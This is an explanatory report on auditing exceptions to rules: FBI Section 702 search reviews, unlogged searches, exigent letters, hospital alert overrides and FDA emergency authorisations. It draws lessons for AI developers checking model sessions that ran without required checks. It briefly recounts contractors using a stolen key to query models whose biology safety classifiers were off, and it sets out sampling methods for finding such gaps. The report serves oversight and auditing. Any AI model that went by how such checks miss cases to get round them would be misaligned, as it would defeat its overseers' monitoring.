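The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year to April 2025. The inspector general thinks written reasons probably contributed. But the FBI also introduced new training, approvals and penalties during these years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each.

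The main reviewers are lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is outside the FBI. They receive logs of the FBI's searches each week and ask its auditors or the agent for more information when needed. Their independence is valuable because people can apply the same standard differently. In 2021 the court called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient", so a reviewer who shared that interpretation would have passed searches that the court considered improper.

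### Sorting 127 broken rules

Between April 20, 2024, and April 20, 2025, the FBI ran about 9,089 searches that its staff labelled as concerning Americans. The division's lawyers found that 127 of these searches broke the rules, including 68 that failed the legal standard itself. The total may include repeated searches, whereas ODNI's yearly totals count each search term once.

An auditor can sort problems with exceptions by cause. A clerical error is a slip in carrying out a proper decision, a procedural error is a missed step such as an approval, and a substantive error is an exception made without a good enough reason.

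| What went wrong | Searches | Met the legal standard? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 | No | Clerical |
| Limits omitted, such as restricting the search to one type of case | 13 | No | Clerical |
| Not enough facts to expect foreign intelligence | 18 | No | Substantive |
| No approval from a lawyer | 49 | Yes | Procedural |
| No approval from the FBI's deputy director for a search concerning the media | 7 | Yes | Procedural |
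| Inadequate written reason | 3 | Yes | Procedural |

Some searches do not fit their category exactly. In 12 of the 13 searches with omitted limits, staff had approval for a narrower search and forgot to apply the limits, but in the other, someone searched for a broader version of the approved term. One of the 18 searches in the substantive group failed because the user entered it incorrectly.

An agent who mistypes a phone number can violate the legal standard, because the agent has facts about one number but searches for another. The error is trivial, but it may expose a stranger's messages just as a deliberate search would. A search without approval may be entirely justified, but the person who ran it skipped the step meant to stop unjustified searches. A log should therefore record both the cause of an error, so that the organisation can decide what to fix, and its effect, so that it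 can tell whether anyone needs a remedy.

The FBI could accurately report that 98.6% of these searches followed all the rules, that 99.3% met the legal standard, or that 99.8% were not classed as lacking enough facts. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. Readers can't interpret such a figure without knowing which errors it includes.

The classification also affects the staff involved. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases of noncompliant searches and found negligence in six. Five of the six employees had not applied the standard thoughtfully, for example by running searches that their training described as unlikely to meet it. The sixth labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without having to write a reason. The FBI also referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional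 or reckless misconduct.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the division's legal judgments instead of examining individual searches, so its figures are only as accurate as those judgments. The FBI's internal auditors also reviewed every search labelled as concerning an American, which might have allowed a check on the division's consistency, but the inspector general considered a comparison impractical. The division and the auditors were checking for somewhat different things, and each could influence the other's findings. For example, the division's lawyers look at the auditors' worksheet before contacting an agent. Agreement between them would therefore be weak evidence that either was right.

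### Checking the facts behind the reason

A reviewer can tell from a written reason whether the facts in it would justify the exception if they were true, but needs other evidence to check that they are true. The division's lawyers can ask for more information, but they start from the FBI's logs and have no independent access to its search systems. They could therefore accept a persuasive reason based on a mistaken fact.

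The FBI's applications to the surveillance court show that checking the underlying facts can reveal a lot. Since 2001, the Woods Procedures have required agents to keep a file with evidence for every factual statement in an application. A supervisor must sign a form confirming that the evidence is there.

In December 2019 the inspector general reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Lucas, a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, writes that the inspector general identified 17 significant errors or omissions. One of these was that the applications overstated the reliability of past information from Christopher Steele, an FBI source. The agent who handled Steele said he would not have approved the description. Nobody had shown it to him, although the procedures required it, and a judge reading the application could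 not have known this.

To learn whether the Page case was unusual, auditors visited eight FBI field offices and compared 29 other applications with their files. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find the original files for four applications, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application.

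Some of these were only gaps in the files, because the auditors had not looked for evidence elsewhere. The Justice Department and the FBI then searched for that evidence and reported the remaining errors to the court. They classed an error as material if it could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause. The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020) gives the totals for June and July 2020, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final totals.

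| Date of count | Applications covered | Material errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | 1 | 63 |
| July 2020 | 29 | 2 | 201 |
| Final count | 29 | 4 | 205 |

The final total was 209 errors. By coincidence, the auditors also counted 209 statements that the file did not adequately support but for which the FBI later found evidence elsewhere. This second group shows that the agents had not kept the evidence they were supposed to check before filing, but not that they misled the court.

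The department concluded that none of the errors undermined the court's findings of probable cause. Even so, many of the "non-material" errors were more than slips. In 93 cases the application differed from its source document, and in 17 the FBI could find no supporting document. One application stated that a target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the country in the evidence was on another continent. In a July 2020 press statement, the FBI gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples of the non-material errors, but 124 of the 201 known at that point were of other kinds. The department and the FBI had prepared the applications, and they also decided which errors were material. The inspector general did not judge whether those decisions were right.

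The supervisors' reviews had missed these problems. A signature was generally the only evidence that a supervisor had looked at a file, so the auditors could not tell how thorough the reviews had been. When the FBI later checked its files for more than 7,000 applications, it found that at least 183 were missing or incomplete, including the first four.

FBI and division lawyers already checked a small number of applications each year. In the reports that Horowitz examined, they had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, and classed none as material. But they told field offices in advance which applications they would check, so staff had time to gather documents. The checks could therefore show whether evidence existed at the time of the review, but not whether the agent had it when applying to the court. Such reviews could still find serious problems. According to the Washington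 Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*, 30 reviews by the division found material errors or omissions in two applications.

The Woods Procedures test whether the statements in an application have support, but not whether the agent left out something important. In May 2020 the division began to check a sample of applications for omissions too, which takes much more time. A reviewer of an AI exemption would face the same choice. The reviewer could check fairly quickly that a laboratory's approval letter is genuine, but would have to look beyond the application to find out what the laboratory did not disclose.

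### Inspectors with direct access

British inspectors examine the records of surveillance warrants directly. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created a commissioner, a current or former senior judge, whose staff inspect the agencies that use surveillance powers. The agencies must give the inspectors the documents and system access they need.

The commissioner's annual report must give the number of errors, the number of serious errors and the number of people the commissioner has told about a serious error affecting them. An error is serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned. The number of serious errors is therefore not a count of unjustified warrants, because it could include a mistyped digit that sends police to the wrong home and would exclude an unjustified warrant that caused no significant harm.

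### Whether reviewers agree

Medical researchers have measured how consistently people judge exceptions. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the dose is too high or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can override the warning, and researchers can later use the patient's records to judge whether the override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 such studies, found that their results varied very widely.

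| Type of warning | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney problems | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
| All types | 46.2% to 96.2% | 29.4% to 100% |

In one study, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore be a sign of poor warnings rather than careless doctors.

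Reviewers within each study usually agreed. Researchers measure this agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across the studies. In the study of dose warnings, a clinical pharmacist and a research assistant used criteria based on published data and guidelines, and their kappa was 0.87.

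*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of drugs that can harm the kidneys, shows how researchers can set up such a review. They randomly selected 300 overrides, 200 from frequent overriders and 100 from other prescribers. One researcher extracted information from each patient's record using set criteria, and a senior doctor then reviewed the case. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements. Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, was 0.93. The reviewers did not know how often each prescriber overrode warnings, so a history of frequent overrides could not make them judge a borderline case more harshly. Because two-thirds of the sampled overrides came from frequent overriders, the raw average would not represent all prescribers.

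High agreement does not guarantee correct judgments, since two reviewers who use the same faulty criteria will make the same mistakes. The studies' results for drug interactions ranged from 0% to 95% appropriate, which may reflect differences in criteria as well as in warnings and patients. An AI developer that reports what share of its exceptions were proper should also publish its criteria. It could also have two people judge some of the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts, and report how often they agreed.

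### How many cases to review

The division can review every FBI search labelled as concerning an American because there are only a few thousand a year. A developer with millions of exempt requests would need to sample them. If a reviewer finds 20 improper cases in a random sample of 400, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of such samples. Among a million exempt requests, this interval would mean roughly 33,000 to 76,000 improper ones.

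The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes, and it requires a random sample. The auditors of the Woods Procedures chose their 29 applications by judgment, so their results can't give an error rate for all FBI applications. The interval should be wider when auditors select whole offices and review their cases, because one person's habits can have a large effect. When the division reviewed 10,667 searches labelled as concerning foreigners at 19 offices and units, it found 149 that broke the rules, including 43 that a single user had run to look for spam.

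A random sample can also miss rare but serious abuse. If ten of 10,000 exceptions were seriously improper, a sample of 400 would have about a two in three chance of missing all of them. It is better to review all the riskiest exceptions and take a random sample of the rest. The division similarly reviews all batch searches and all searches involving sensitive subjects such as politicians and journalists.

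### When review discourages proper use

Some FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the amount of checking had caused "audit fatigue". They said colleagues were avoiding searches because the likely benefit was too small to justify the effort. Some staff called the penalties for noncompliant searches "FISA jail". When a request needed the deputy director's approval, getting it could take weeks or months.

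The evidence for this is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewed staff who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves, though people may be unwilling to admit this to an inspector general. Review can also make staff more confident. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general they appreciated the "top cover" this gave them.

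Most of the searches that the FBI stopped making would probably have met the legal standard, although many might have found nothing useful. In 2022 the FBI used about 119,000 search terms for Americans, and 3.1% of the searches that the division reviewed that year failed the standard. If the same share applied to those terms, ending every improper search would have removed about 3,700 of them, but by 2024 the total had fallen by nearly 114,000.

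Some of the deterrent effect may be avoidable. The inspector general found that staff involved in a noncompliant search do not automatically lose access to the data, and that officials sometimes waive suspension for mistakes such as typing errors. But *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* states that they lose access immediately while the FBI reviews the case, and staff who have heard only this account have good reason to worry about a typing error. The FBI has introduced a faster process for people with a few such errors. Having one office contact staff instead of two would also reduce the burden without reducing the number of searches reviewed.

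To find out whether people use an exception too little, a reviewer has to examine cases in which they did not use it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of hospital drug warnings, reviewed 182 cases in which doctors had not overridden a warning as well as 200 in which they had. Only 28 of the 382 warnings (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant warnings could be higher across all drugs. But a doctor who changes a good prescription because of an irrelevant warning makes a mistake that a review of overrides alone would miss.

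The FBI could similarly sample investigations in which nobody searched for an American and ask independent reviewers whether the facts would have justified a search. If the FBI missed information it already held about a threat because an agent had decided that a justified search was not worth the trouble, that would be strong evidence of a problem.

Records of refusals would also help, but the FBI does not track requests that the deputy director turns down. A former deputy director, Paul Abbate, recalled refusing several, and another witness remembered "two or three". Without records, nobody can check whether those refusals were right.

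A developer could test directly whether stricter review deters requests by introducing it for some teams before others. If those teams made fewer proper requests than the rest, and the share of their requests that were improper did not fall, the stricter review would be discouraging legitimate work without making the exceptions better justified.

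## Finding exceptions that were never logged

A reviewer can judge only the exceptions that someone recognised and recorded. The Justice Department's audit of FBI searches for Americans covered every search that FBI staff had labelled that way, but it missed any that staff mislabelled or did not realise they were running. Finding such cases takes evidence from outside the log.

### A tool that nobody counted as a search

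Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for storing intercepted messages had included a participants filter, also called the "advanced filter function". An agent who looked up a foreign target's email address under Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, might get 2,000 messages. The agent could then open a list of people in contact with the target, some of whom might be Americans, and choose to read only one person's messages.

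The FBI regarded this as sorting results it already had, so the system did not prompt for a reason or an approval and kept no record of each use. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem in August 2024 while reviewing a field office. In February 2025 they concluded that choosing a person from the list ran a new search, with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off later that month, rebuilt it so that each use counts as a search and brings up the usual prompts, and turned it back on the same year.

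The filter existed in 2014, before the rules it later broke. Congress first required records of search terms for Americans in 2018, and the requirements for written reasons and approvals came later. The filter therefore became a source of unlogged exceptions without anyone changing it. The FBI might have caught this by checking its existing tools whenever the rules changed.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 is unknown, because the published totals of 5,518 and 7,413 leave out uses of the filter. The filter dates from 2014, so the totals for earlier years leave them out too. The 98.6% compliance rate also excludes them because it covers only labelled searches.

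The Board's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always returned messages that the first search had already found. The Justice Department expected that most uses would have met the legal standard if the first search did. These are good arguments about how much data the FBI retrieved, but they are weaker about how staff used it. An agent with 2,000 messages might never have noticed an American who appeared in 12 of them. The filter let the agent single out that person without giving a reason, which the rules on searching for Americans were meant to prevent.

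The department found no evidence that anyone had used the filter for improper searches. But it told the surveillance court that it did not have the historical data to check.

### The unpublished ruling on similar tools

The court returned to the subject on March 17, 2026, when it approved another year of surveillance under Section 702 but objected to filter tools at the agencies that can see the raw data. The public learned of this on April 9 from The New York Times, which had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress. According to The American Prospect, both the FBI and the National Security Agency use such tools, and the court told the agencies to re-engineer them to follow the rules on searching for Americans.

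The ruling is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI's rebuilt filter is one of the tools or how many searches were involved. In a June letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that the ruling describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The law gave the government 180 days, until September 13, to release it. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026) reports that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. A third senator has said that the Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that limit the filters. The official fact sheet that gives the FBI a 98.9% compliance rate does not mention the court's findings.

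Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the March approval lets collection continue until March 17, 2027. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not settled this by November 18, and the government had not published the March order by early December. Congress may therefore vote on the rules for these searches before the public can read what the court found.

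### Emergency letters for telephone records

Staff may also knowingly depart from the normal procedure by using a route that has no log. From 2003 to 2006, a unit at FBI headquarters did this when it used "exigent letters" to request customers' call records from telephone companies on the grounds of an emergency.

The FBI normally obtained such records with a national security letter, a written demand in which a senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation. The law also let companies hand over records voluntarily in a real emergency. In the exigent letters, the FBI typically claimed that there was an emergency and that it had already sent prosecutors a request for a subpoena.

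In March 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the unit had sent at least 739 of these letters to three telephone companies, asking about roughly 3,000 telephone numbers. Many of the requests involved no emergency, and often nobody had asked prosecutors for the promised subpoena. A second report, in March 2008, said the FBI had issued 11 "blanket" national security letters in 2006 to justify obtaining records it already held.

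The inspector general's final report on the subject, in January 2010, put the number of exigent letters at 722. It also found that staff had requested records by email, by telephone and on sticky notes. Telephone company employees who worked in the FBI unit's offices sometimes told staff what the records contained before receiving any formal request. In one leak investigation, the FBI obtained reporters' call records without the attorney general's approval, which its rules required.

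The FBI's internal records did not show any of this. Its lawyers kept a database of national security letters, which they used for reports to Congress, but exigent letters were not national security letters, so nobody entered them. An auditor could have checked every entry without learning that exigent letters existed. The unit also did not reliably track which requests still lacked the promised paperwork. To find the exigent letters, investigators had to start from the telephone records the FBI held and ask how it had obtained each one.

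### Sampling the cases labelled ordinary

Reviewers can also look for exceptions among the cases that nobody marked as exceptions. At the FBI, they can do this partly because of a 2018 court ruling. The bureau had wanted to record all its Section 702 searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, arguing that checking each person's status would take time away from investigations. According to *Summary: Recent Rulings by the FISC and FISCR* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019), the surveillance court held that such a record did not meet the law's requirements, and an appeal court agreed. Once the FBI labelled its searches, reviewers could sample those labelled as concerning foreigners and look for Americans among them.

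In the year after the 2024 reform law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 11,165 searches labeled as foreign. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were about Americans. Of those 66 searches, 59 lacked the required approval.

One user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the errors. Without those, the rate would have been under 0.3%. Nearly all the mislabelled searches came from reviews of particular offices, so the 0.6% may not be typical of the whole FBI. The lawyers also took a random sample of 498 searches from across the bureau and found two that were mislabelled, or 0.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

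Even a rate this low could mean many unlogged exceptions, because ordinary cases usually far outnumber logged exceptions. FBI staff labelled about 9,089 searches as concerning Americans that year. If they had also run 1.5 million searches labelled as foreign, a 0.6% error rate would mean about 9,000 mislabelled searches concerning Americans, roughly doubling the total.

Staff also labelled some searches for foreigners as searches for Americans. Between June 2024 and May 2025, reviewers found about 301 of these, including 113 that staff had mislabelled on purpose while testing the system. These labels inflate the count but do little harm, since they only give foreigners extra protection. Labelling an American as a foreigner is more worrying because the user can then search without writing a reason or getting approval.

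The inspector general's 2007 review shows how much a sample can add to staff's own reports. Over three years, employees across the FBI had reported 26 possible violations involving national security letters. Investigators read 77 case files at four field offices and found another 22 that nobody had reported.

Reviewers can sample only what was recorded. Uses of the participants filter left no entries in the record, so even a very large sample of recorded searches could not have included one.

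### When a sample finds nothing

In 2021 the Justice Department told the surveillance court that over three months the FBI had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The court replied that this "strains credulity". A finding of zero is convincing only if the search was thorough. If reviewers check a random sample and find no unlogged exceptions, they can calculate how common such exceptions could still plausibly be.

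Suppose an AI developer's reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen sessions with a model and find no unlogged exceptions. If 0.1% of all sessions contained one, the chance that a sample of 3,000 would contain none is about 5% (0.999^3000). The reviewers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. But if the developer ran 10 million sessions, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 sessions with unlogged exceptions.

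A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases reviewed. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as much work:

| Random sessions reviewed, with nothing found | Highest rate still plausible | Possible cases in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every unlogged exception they see. If they miss half, the limits double, so finding none in 3,000 sessions would put the upper limit at 20,000 cases in 10 million. The developer could measure the miss rate by planting known examples in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

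Reviewers who want to find unlogged exceptions, rather than estimate how common they are, would do better to look where problems are likely. They might start with new tools, or with accounts whose activity has suddenly grown. Reviewing 300 sessions chosen this way might turn up exceptions that a random sample of 3,000 would miss.

### Comparing the log with someone else's record

When an exception involves another organisation, that organisation may have its own record of it. For example, police need a telephone company's help with many wiretaps, and the company has to record the orders it receives and the work it bills for.

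Albert Gidari, a lawyer who had represented telephone companies, used this fact in 2015 to check the courts' annual wiretap report. The report counted 3,554 wiretaps for 2014. Four large telephone companies had together disclosed about 10,700, roughly three times as many. Gidari argued that the figures were inconsistent.

Different counting methods could account for part of the gap. One court order can cover several phones, possibly with different companies, and a company may count an extension as a new wiretap. But the average order would have to produce about three entries in the companies' records to explain the whole gap. Some orders may well do that, but since nobody penalises missing reports, it seems likely that some wiretaps went unreported.

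An auditor cannot tell how many orders went unlogged by comparing totals, and would need to match individual orders by court, date and telephone number. If an order in a company's files had no official entry, the entry would be either late or never made, and the auditor could ask the prosecutor which. An official entry for an order that the company cannot find would suggest that the company's record has gaps too.

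A developer can make a similar comparison between two of its own systems if they record different things. Anthropic's contractors exchanged around 133 million messages with models whose biology classifiers were off. If anyone had compared the number of exchanges the models answered with the number the classifiers checked, they would have found a very large difference. This would have worked even if everyone had forgotten the contractors' platforms, as long as the first count covered all use of the models.

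### Estimating what two checks both missed

Auditors can also use two incomplete checks to roughly estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one team searches a developer's server records and finds 120 unlogged exceptions. A second team, working independently and using billing data, finds 80. Of these, 48 are on both teams' lists.

The second team found 48 of the first team's 120 cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the cases, then its 80 cases are 40% of the total, and the total is 200 (120 × 80 ÷ 48). Together the teams found 152 different cases (120 + 80 − the 48 that both found), so about 48 remain unseen. The match between the two 48s is a coincidence. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

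With these numbers, a 95% interval that accounts only for chance runs from about 170 to 230 total cases, so there would be roughly 20 to 75 unseen cases.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the checks are independent, meaning that a case found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious cases. Suppose there were really 300 exceptions. Independent teams that found 120 and 80 would share about 32. If the teams instead shared 48 because both had noticed the obvious ones, the formula would still give a total of 200, and the developer would think 48 cases were missing when 148 were.

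Teams that pass each other leads cause the same error, as the two sets of reviewers who check FBI searches do. The bureau's auditors keep their results in a continually updated spreadsheet, so it can be hard to tell who found a problem first. For the estimate to work, each team would have to finish its list before seeing the other's.

Keeping the lists separate does not help with cases that neither team could have found. If another 300 exceptions had left no trace in either the server records or the billing data, the estimate would be the same. When two checks rely on similar evidence, treating the result as a minimum is safer. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if the teams divide the offices between them and have little chance of finding the same case.

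### Tips and outside reports

Some exceptions are discovered only because someone reports them, as when an outside tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors who were using a stolen key. Tips are most useful for finding a kind of problem that reviewers did not know to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because they depend on who notices and who is willing to report it.

In the year after the reform law, three FBI field offices self-reported a total of four faulty searches for Americans, while the Justice Department's reviewers identified 127. Self-reports made up only about 3% of the known cases. Staff may have seen little point in reporting mistakes that auditors would find within weeks, so the share of self-reports might be higher at an organisation with less thorough audits.

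The people with the most reason to complain may be unable to. An American whose messages an agent singled out with the participants filter would normally never find out. People who operate the system or supply the data, such as engineers, contractors and telephone company employees, are more often able to notice an unlogged exception, so any reporting channel needs to be open to them.

Someone also has to act on reports of unlogged exceptions. According to the inspector general's 2007 review, FBI lawyers knew about the exigent letters by late 2004. They tried to improve how the unit used the letters instead of ending the practice, which continued into 2006.

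Finding one unlogged exception should also lead to a search for others like it. Before news of the court's March 2026 ruling came out, Just Security warned that other FBI systems or other agencies might have tools like the participants filter, and urged Congress to make the government explain how it was checking for them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which wants a warrant requirement for these searches, told The American Prospect that Congress should define a search to include any attempt to find an American's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved".

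Such a definition would cover a new tool from its first day, without anyone having to decide whether it counts. An AI developer could similarly define an exception as any answer a model gives without the required check, whichever setting, account or platform made that possible.

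## Emergency use authorisations for medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines, vaccines and medical tests companies may sell. When it allows an unapproved product in an emergency, it issues a public letter that sets out its reasons and conditions. This emergency use authorisation is a waiver because it excuses a particular product from normal approval. The FDA publishes far more about its exceptions than judges, who seal the reasons for each wiretap, or the FBI, which keeps its reasons for searches in internal systems.

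FDA used this power hundreds of times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Outsiders could check some of its reasoning in detail, but FDA often did not know how many people were using a product or what happened to them. It also let companies and laboratories offer hundreds of tests that it had not reviewed.

### From declaration to letter

Before FDA considers any particular product, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), Homeland Security or Defense determines that a threat such as a disease or chemical weapon exists, or could well arise. The HHS secretary then declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a type of product. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists four such declarations for COVID-19, made between February 4 and March 27, 2020, covering tests, respirators, other devices, and drugs and vaccines. The secretary can also make a declaration before an emergency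 happens, as in August 2025, when the secretary made one for animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a parasite, because of a "significant potential" for an emergency.

A developer can then apply. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), FDA must make four findings:

- the threat named in the declaration causes a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
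- the available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against it;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

The emergency standard, that a product "may be effective", is much lower than the standard for normal approval, which for a test requires reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. A manufacturer's emergency application for a test is also shorter, at 100 to 200 pages compared with about 2,000 for full approval, according to *COVID-19* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

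FDA sets conditions in its letter authorising a product. Developers of COVID-19 tests had to supply fact sheets for health workers, collect data on the test's performance, report suspected false results and get FDA's permission to change the test. FDA announces each authorisation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and must post any later revisions on its website.

FDA can revoke an authorisation if the product no longer meets the criteria, or to protect public health or safety. The health secretary can also terminate the declaration, which ends every authorisation that depends on it. Declarations used to lapse after a year unless renewed, as FDA guidance from the time described, but Congress has since removed that limit.

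An exception log could include three features of this procedure, though all three had weaknesses in practice: published reasons for each decision, a duty to report harm, and a stated event that ends the exception.

### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

On March 28, 2020, FDA authorised two closely related malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for patients hospitalised with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, on June 15. The memorandum attached to the revocation letter (FDA, 2020) describes the evidence behind both decisions.

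| Question | Evidence in March | Evidence in June |
|---|---|---|
| Could the drugs stop the virus? | They did in laboratory cells, at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses | The suggested doses were unlikely to have an antiviral effect |
| Did patients clear the virus faster? | A brief report on 100 patients in China and a non-randomised French study of 20 suggested so | A randomised trial of 150 patients found no difference |
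| Did fewer patients die? | No direct evidence; FDA expected that less virus would mean better health | 25.7% of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine died, against 23.5% of 3,132 given usual care |
| What did treatment guidelines recommend? | Several countries, including China and Korea, included the drugs | US guidelines did not recommend them outside clinical trials |
| Were the drugs safe? | Doctors knew the risks from long use against malaria, lupus and arthritis | FDA had 109 reports of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal |

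The death rates come from RECOVERY, a large British trial that assigned patients to treatments at random. The difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, but the investigators concluded that the results ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths.

Most of the June evidence was new, so it cannot show that FDA was wrong in March. The exception is a mistake about doses, which FDA's pharmacologists found when they rechecked laboratory studies the agency had relied on in March. The studies had measured the drug in the fluid around cells. The right comparison was with the amount circulating freely in a patient's body, but the original comparison used the much larger amount that builds up in lung tissue. A reviewer could fairly count this mistake against the original decision, because the studies were already available. It was an easy mistake to make, however, since many published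 papers had used the same method.

A pharmacologist outside FDA can check this argument because the memorandum names the studies. Outsiders had less information when FDA first authorised COVID-19 treatments. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) found that FDA, which publishes its scientific reviews when it fully approves a drug, did not consistently do so for emergency authorisations. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Disclosures for Covid-19 Products Inconsistent, GAO Says* (2020) names hydroxychloroquine as one of the treatments affected. FDA then began publishing its reviews of authorised treatments and detailed memoranda on vaccines, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

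Published reasons cannot show whether anything else influenced a decision. President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and The Nation (Thailand)'s *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports harsh criticism that FDA had put politics ahead of science. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe repeated political pressure on health officials during the pandemic. The applicant was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an HHS office, rather than a drug company, so applicant and approver both answered to the same secretary. FDA also gave the practical reason that doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made it harder to supply clinical trials and patients with other diseases.

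The reporting requirement largely failed. Health workers were supposed to submit each patient's outcome through an online form. By late May the national stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities, but the government had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Nobody could calculate what share of treated patients this was, because FDA did not know how many courses had reached hospitals. Of the patients with a reported outcome, 31.7% had died, but without a comparison group nobody could tell from this figure whether the drug had helped or harmed them.

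FDA could not calculate the rate of heart problems either, because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs. Only five of the 385 side-effect reports it reviewed mentioned use under the emergency authorisation. Hydroxychloroquine was already an approved medicine, so doctors could prescribe it for COVID-19 without the authorisation and could still obtain it after FDA revoked the authorisation.

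### Antibody tests sold without authorisation

Antibody tests look for signs of past infection in the blood. On March 16, 2020, FDA announced that developers could sell them without an authorisation if they checked that the tests worked, notified FDA and told users certain things, including that FDA had not reviewed the test. FDA saw the tests mainly as a way to study how the virus had spread, and it wanted its reviewers to concentrate on tests for current infections.

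This was enforcement discretion, in which an agency chooses not to act against people who break a rule. It worked as a single exception for a whole class of products, and FDA made none of the four findings for individual tests. It also removed the duty to report poor performance, because that duty comes from the authorisation letter.

By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. FDA had reviewed only 12 by early May. Some tests performed badly, and others were falsely claimed to diagnose COVID-19 or to have FDA approval. Even a small error rate matters when few people have had a disease. If 5% of a city's residents have been infected and a test is wrong 5% of the time, half of its positive results will be false.

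On May 4 FDA told manufacturers to apply for authorisation within 10 business days, but let them keep selling their tests while they waited. The National Cancer Institute, a government research body, had begun to evaluate antibody tests in its own laboratories, and FDA published the results. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that by early 2021 FDA had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute evaluated. That share may not apply to all antibody tests, because the institute did not choose tests at random and some were ones FDA already needed more data on.

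By July 2021 FDA had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list of those it would tolerate. It removed some because the manufacturer had not applied in time, so not all 268 were necessarily inaccurate. But two senior FDA officials later called the March policy "flawed".

### Too few exceptions, then too many

FDA had relaxed its rules partly because it had authorised too few tests at the start of the pandemic. On February 4, 2020, it authorised a diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving the complete application. Within a week, public health laboratories were reporting problems with the test, and by February 21 only seven of them were using it. FDA did not authorise another until February 29.

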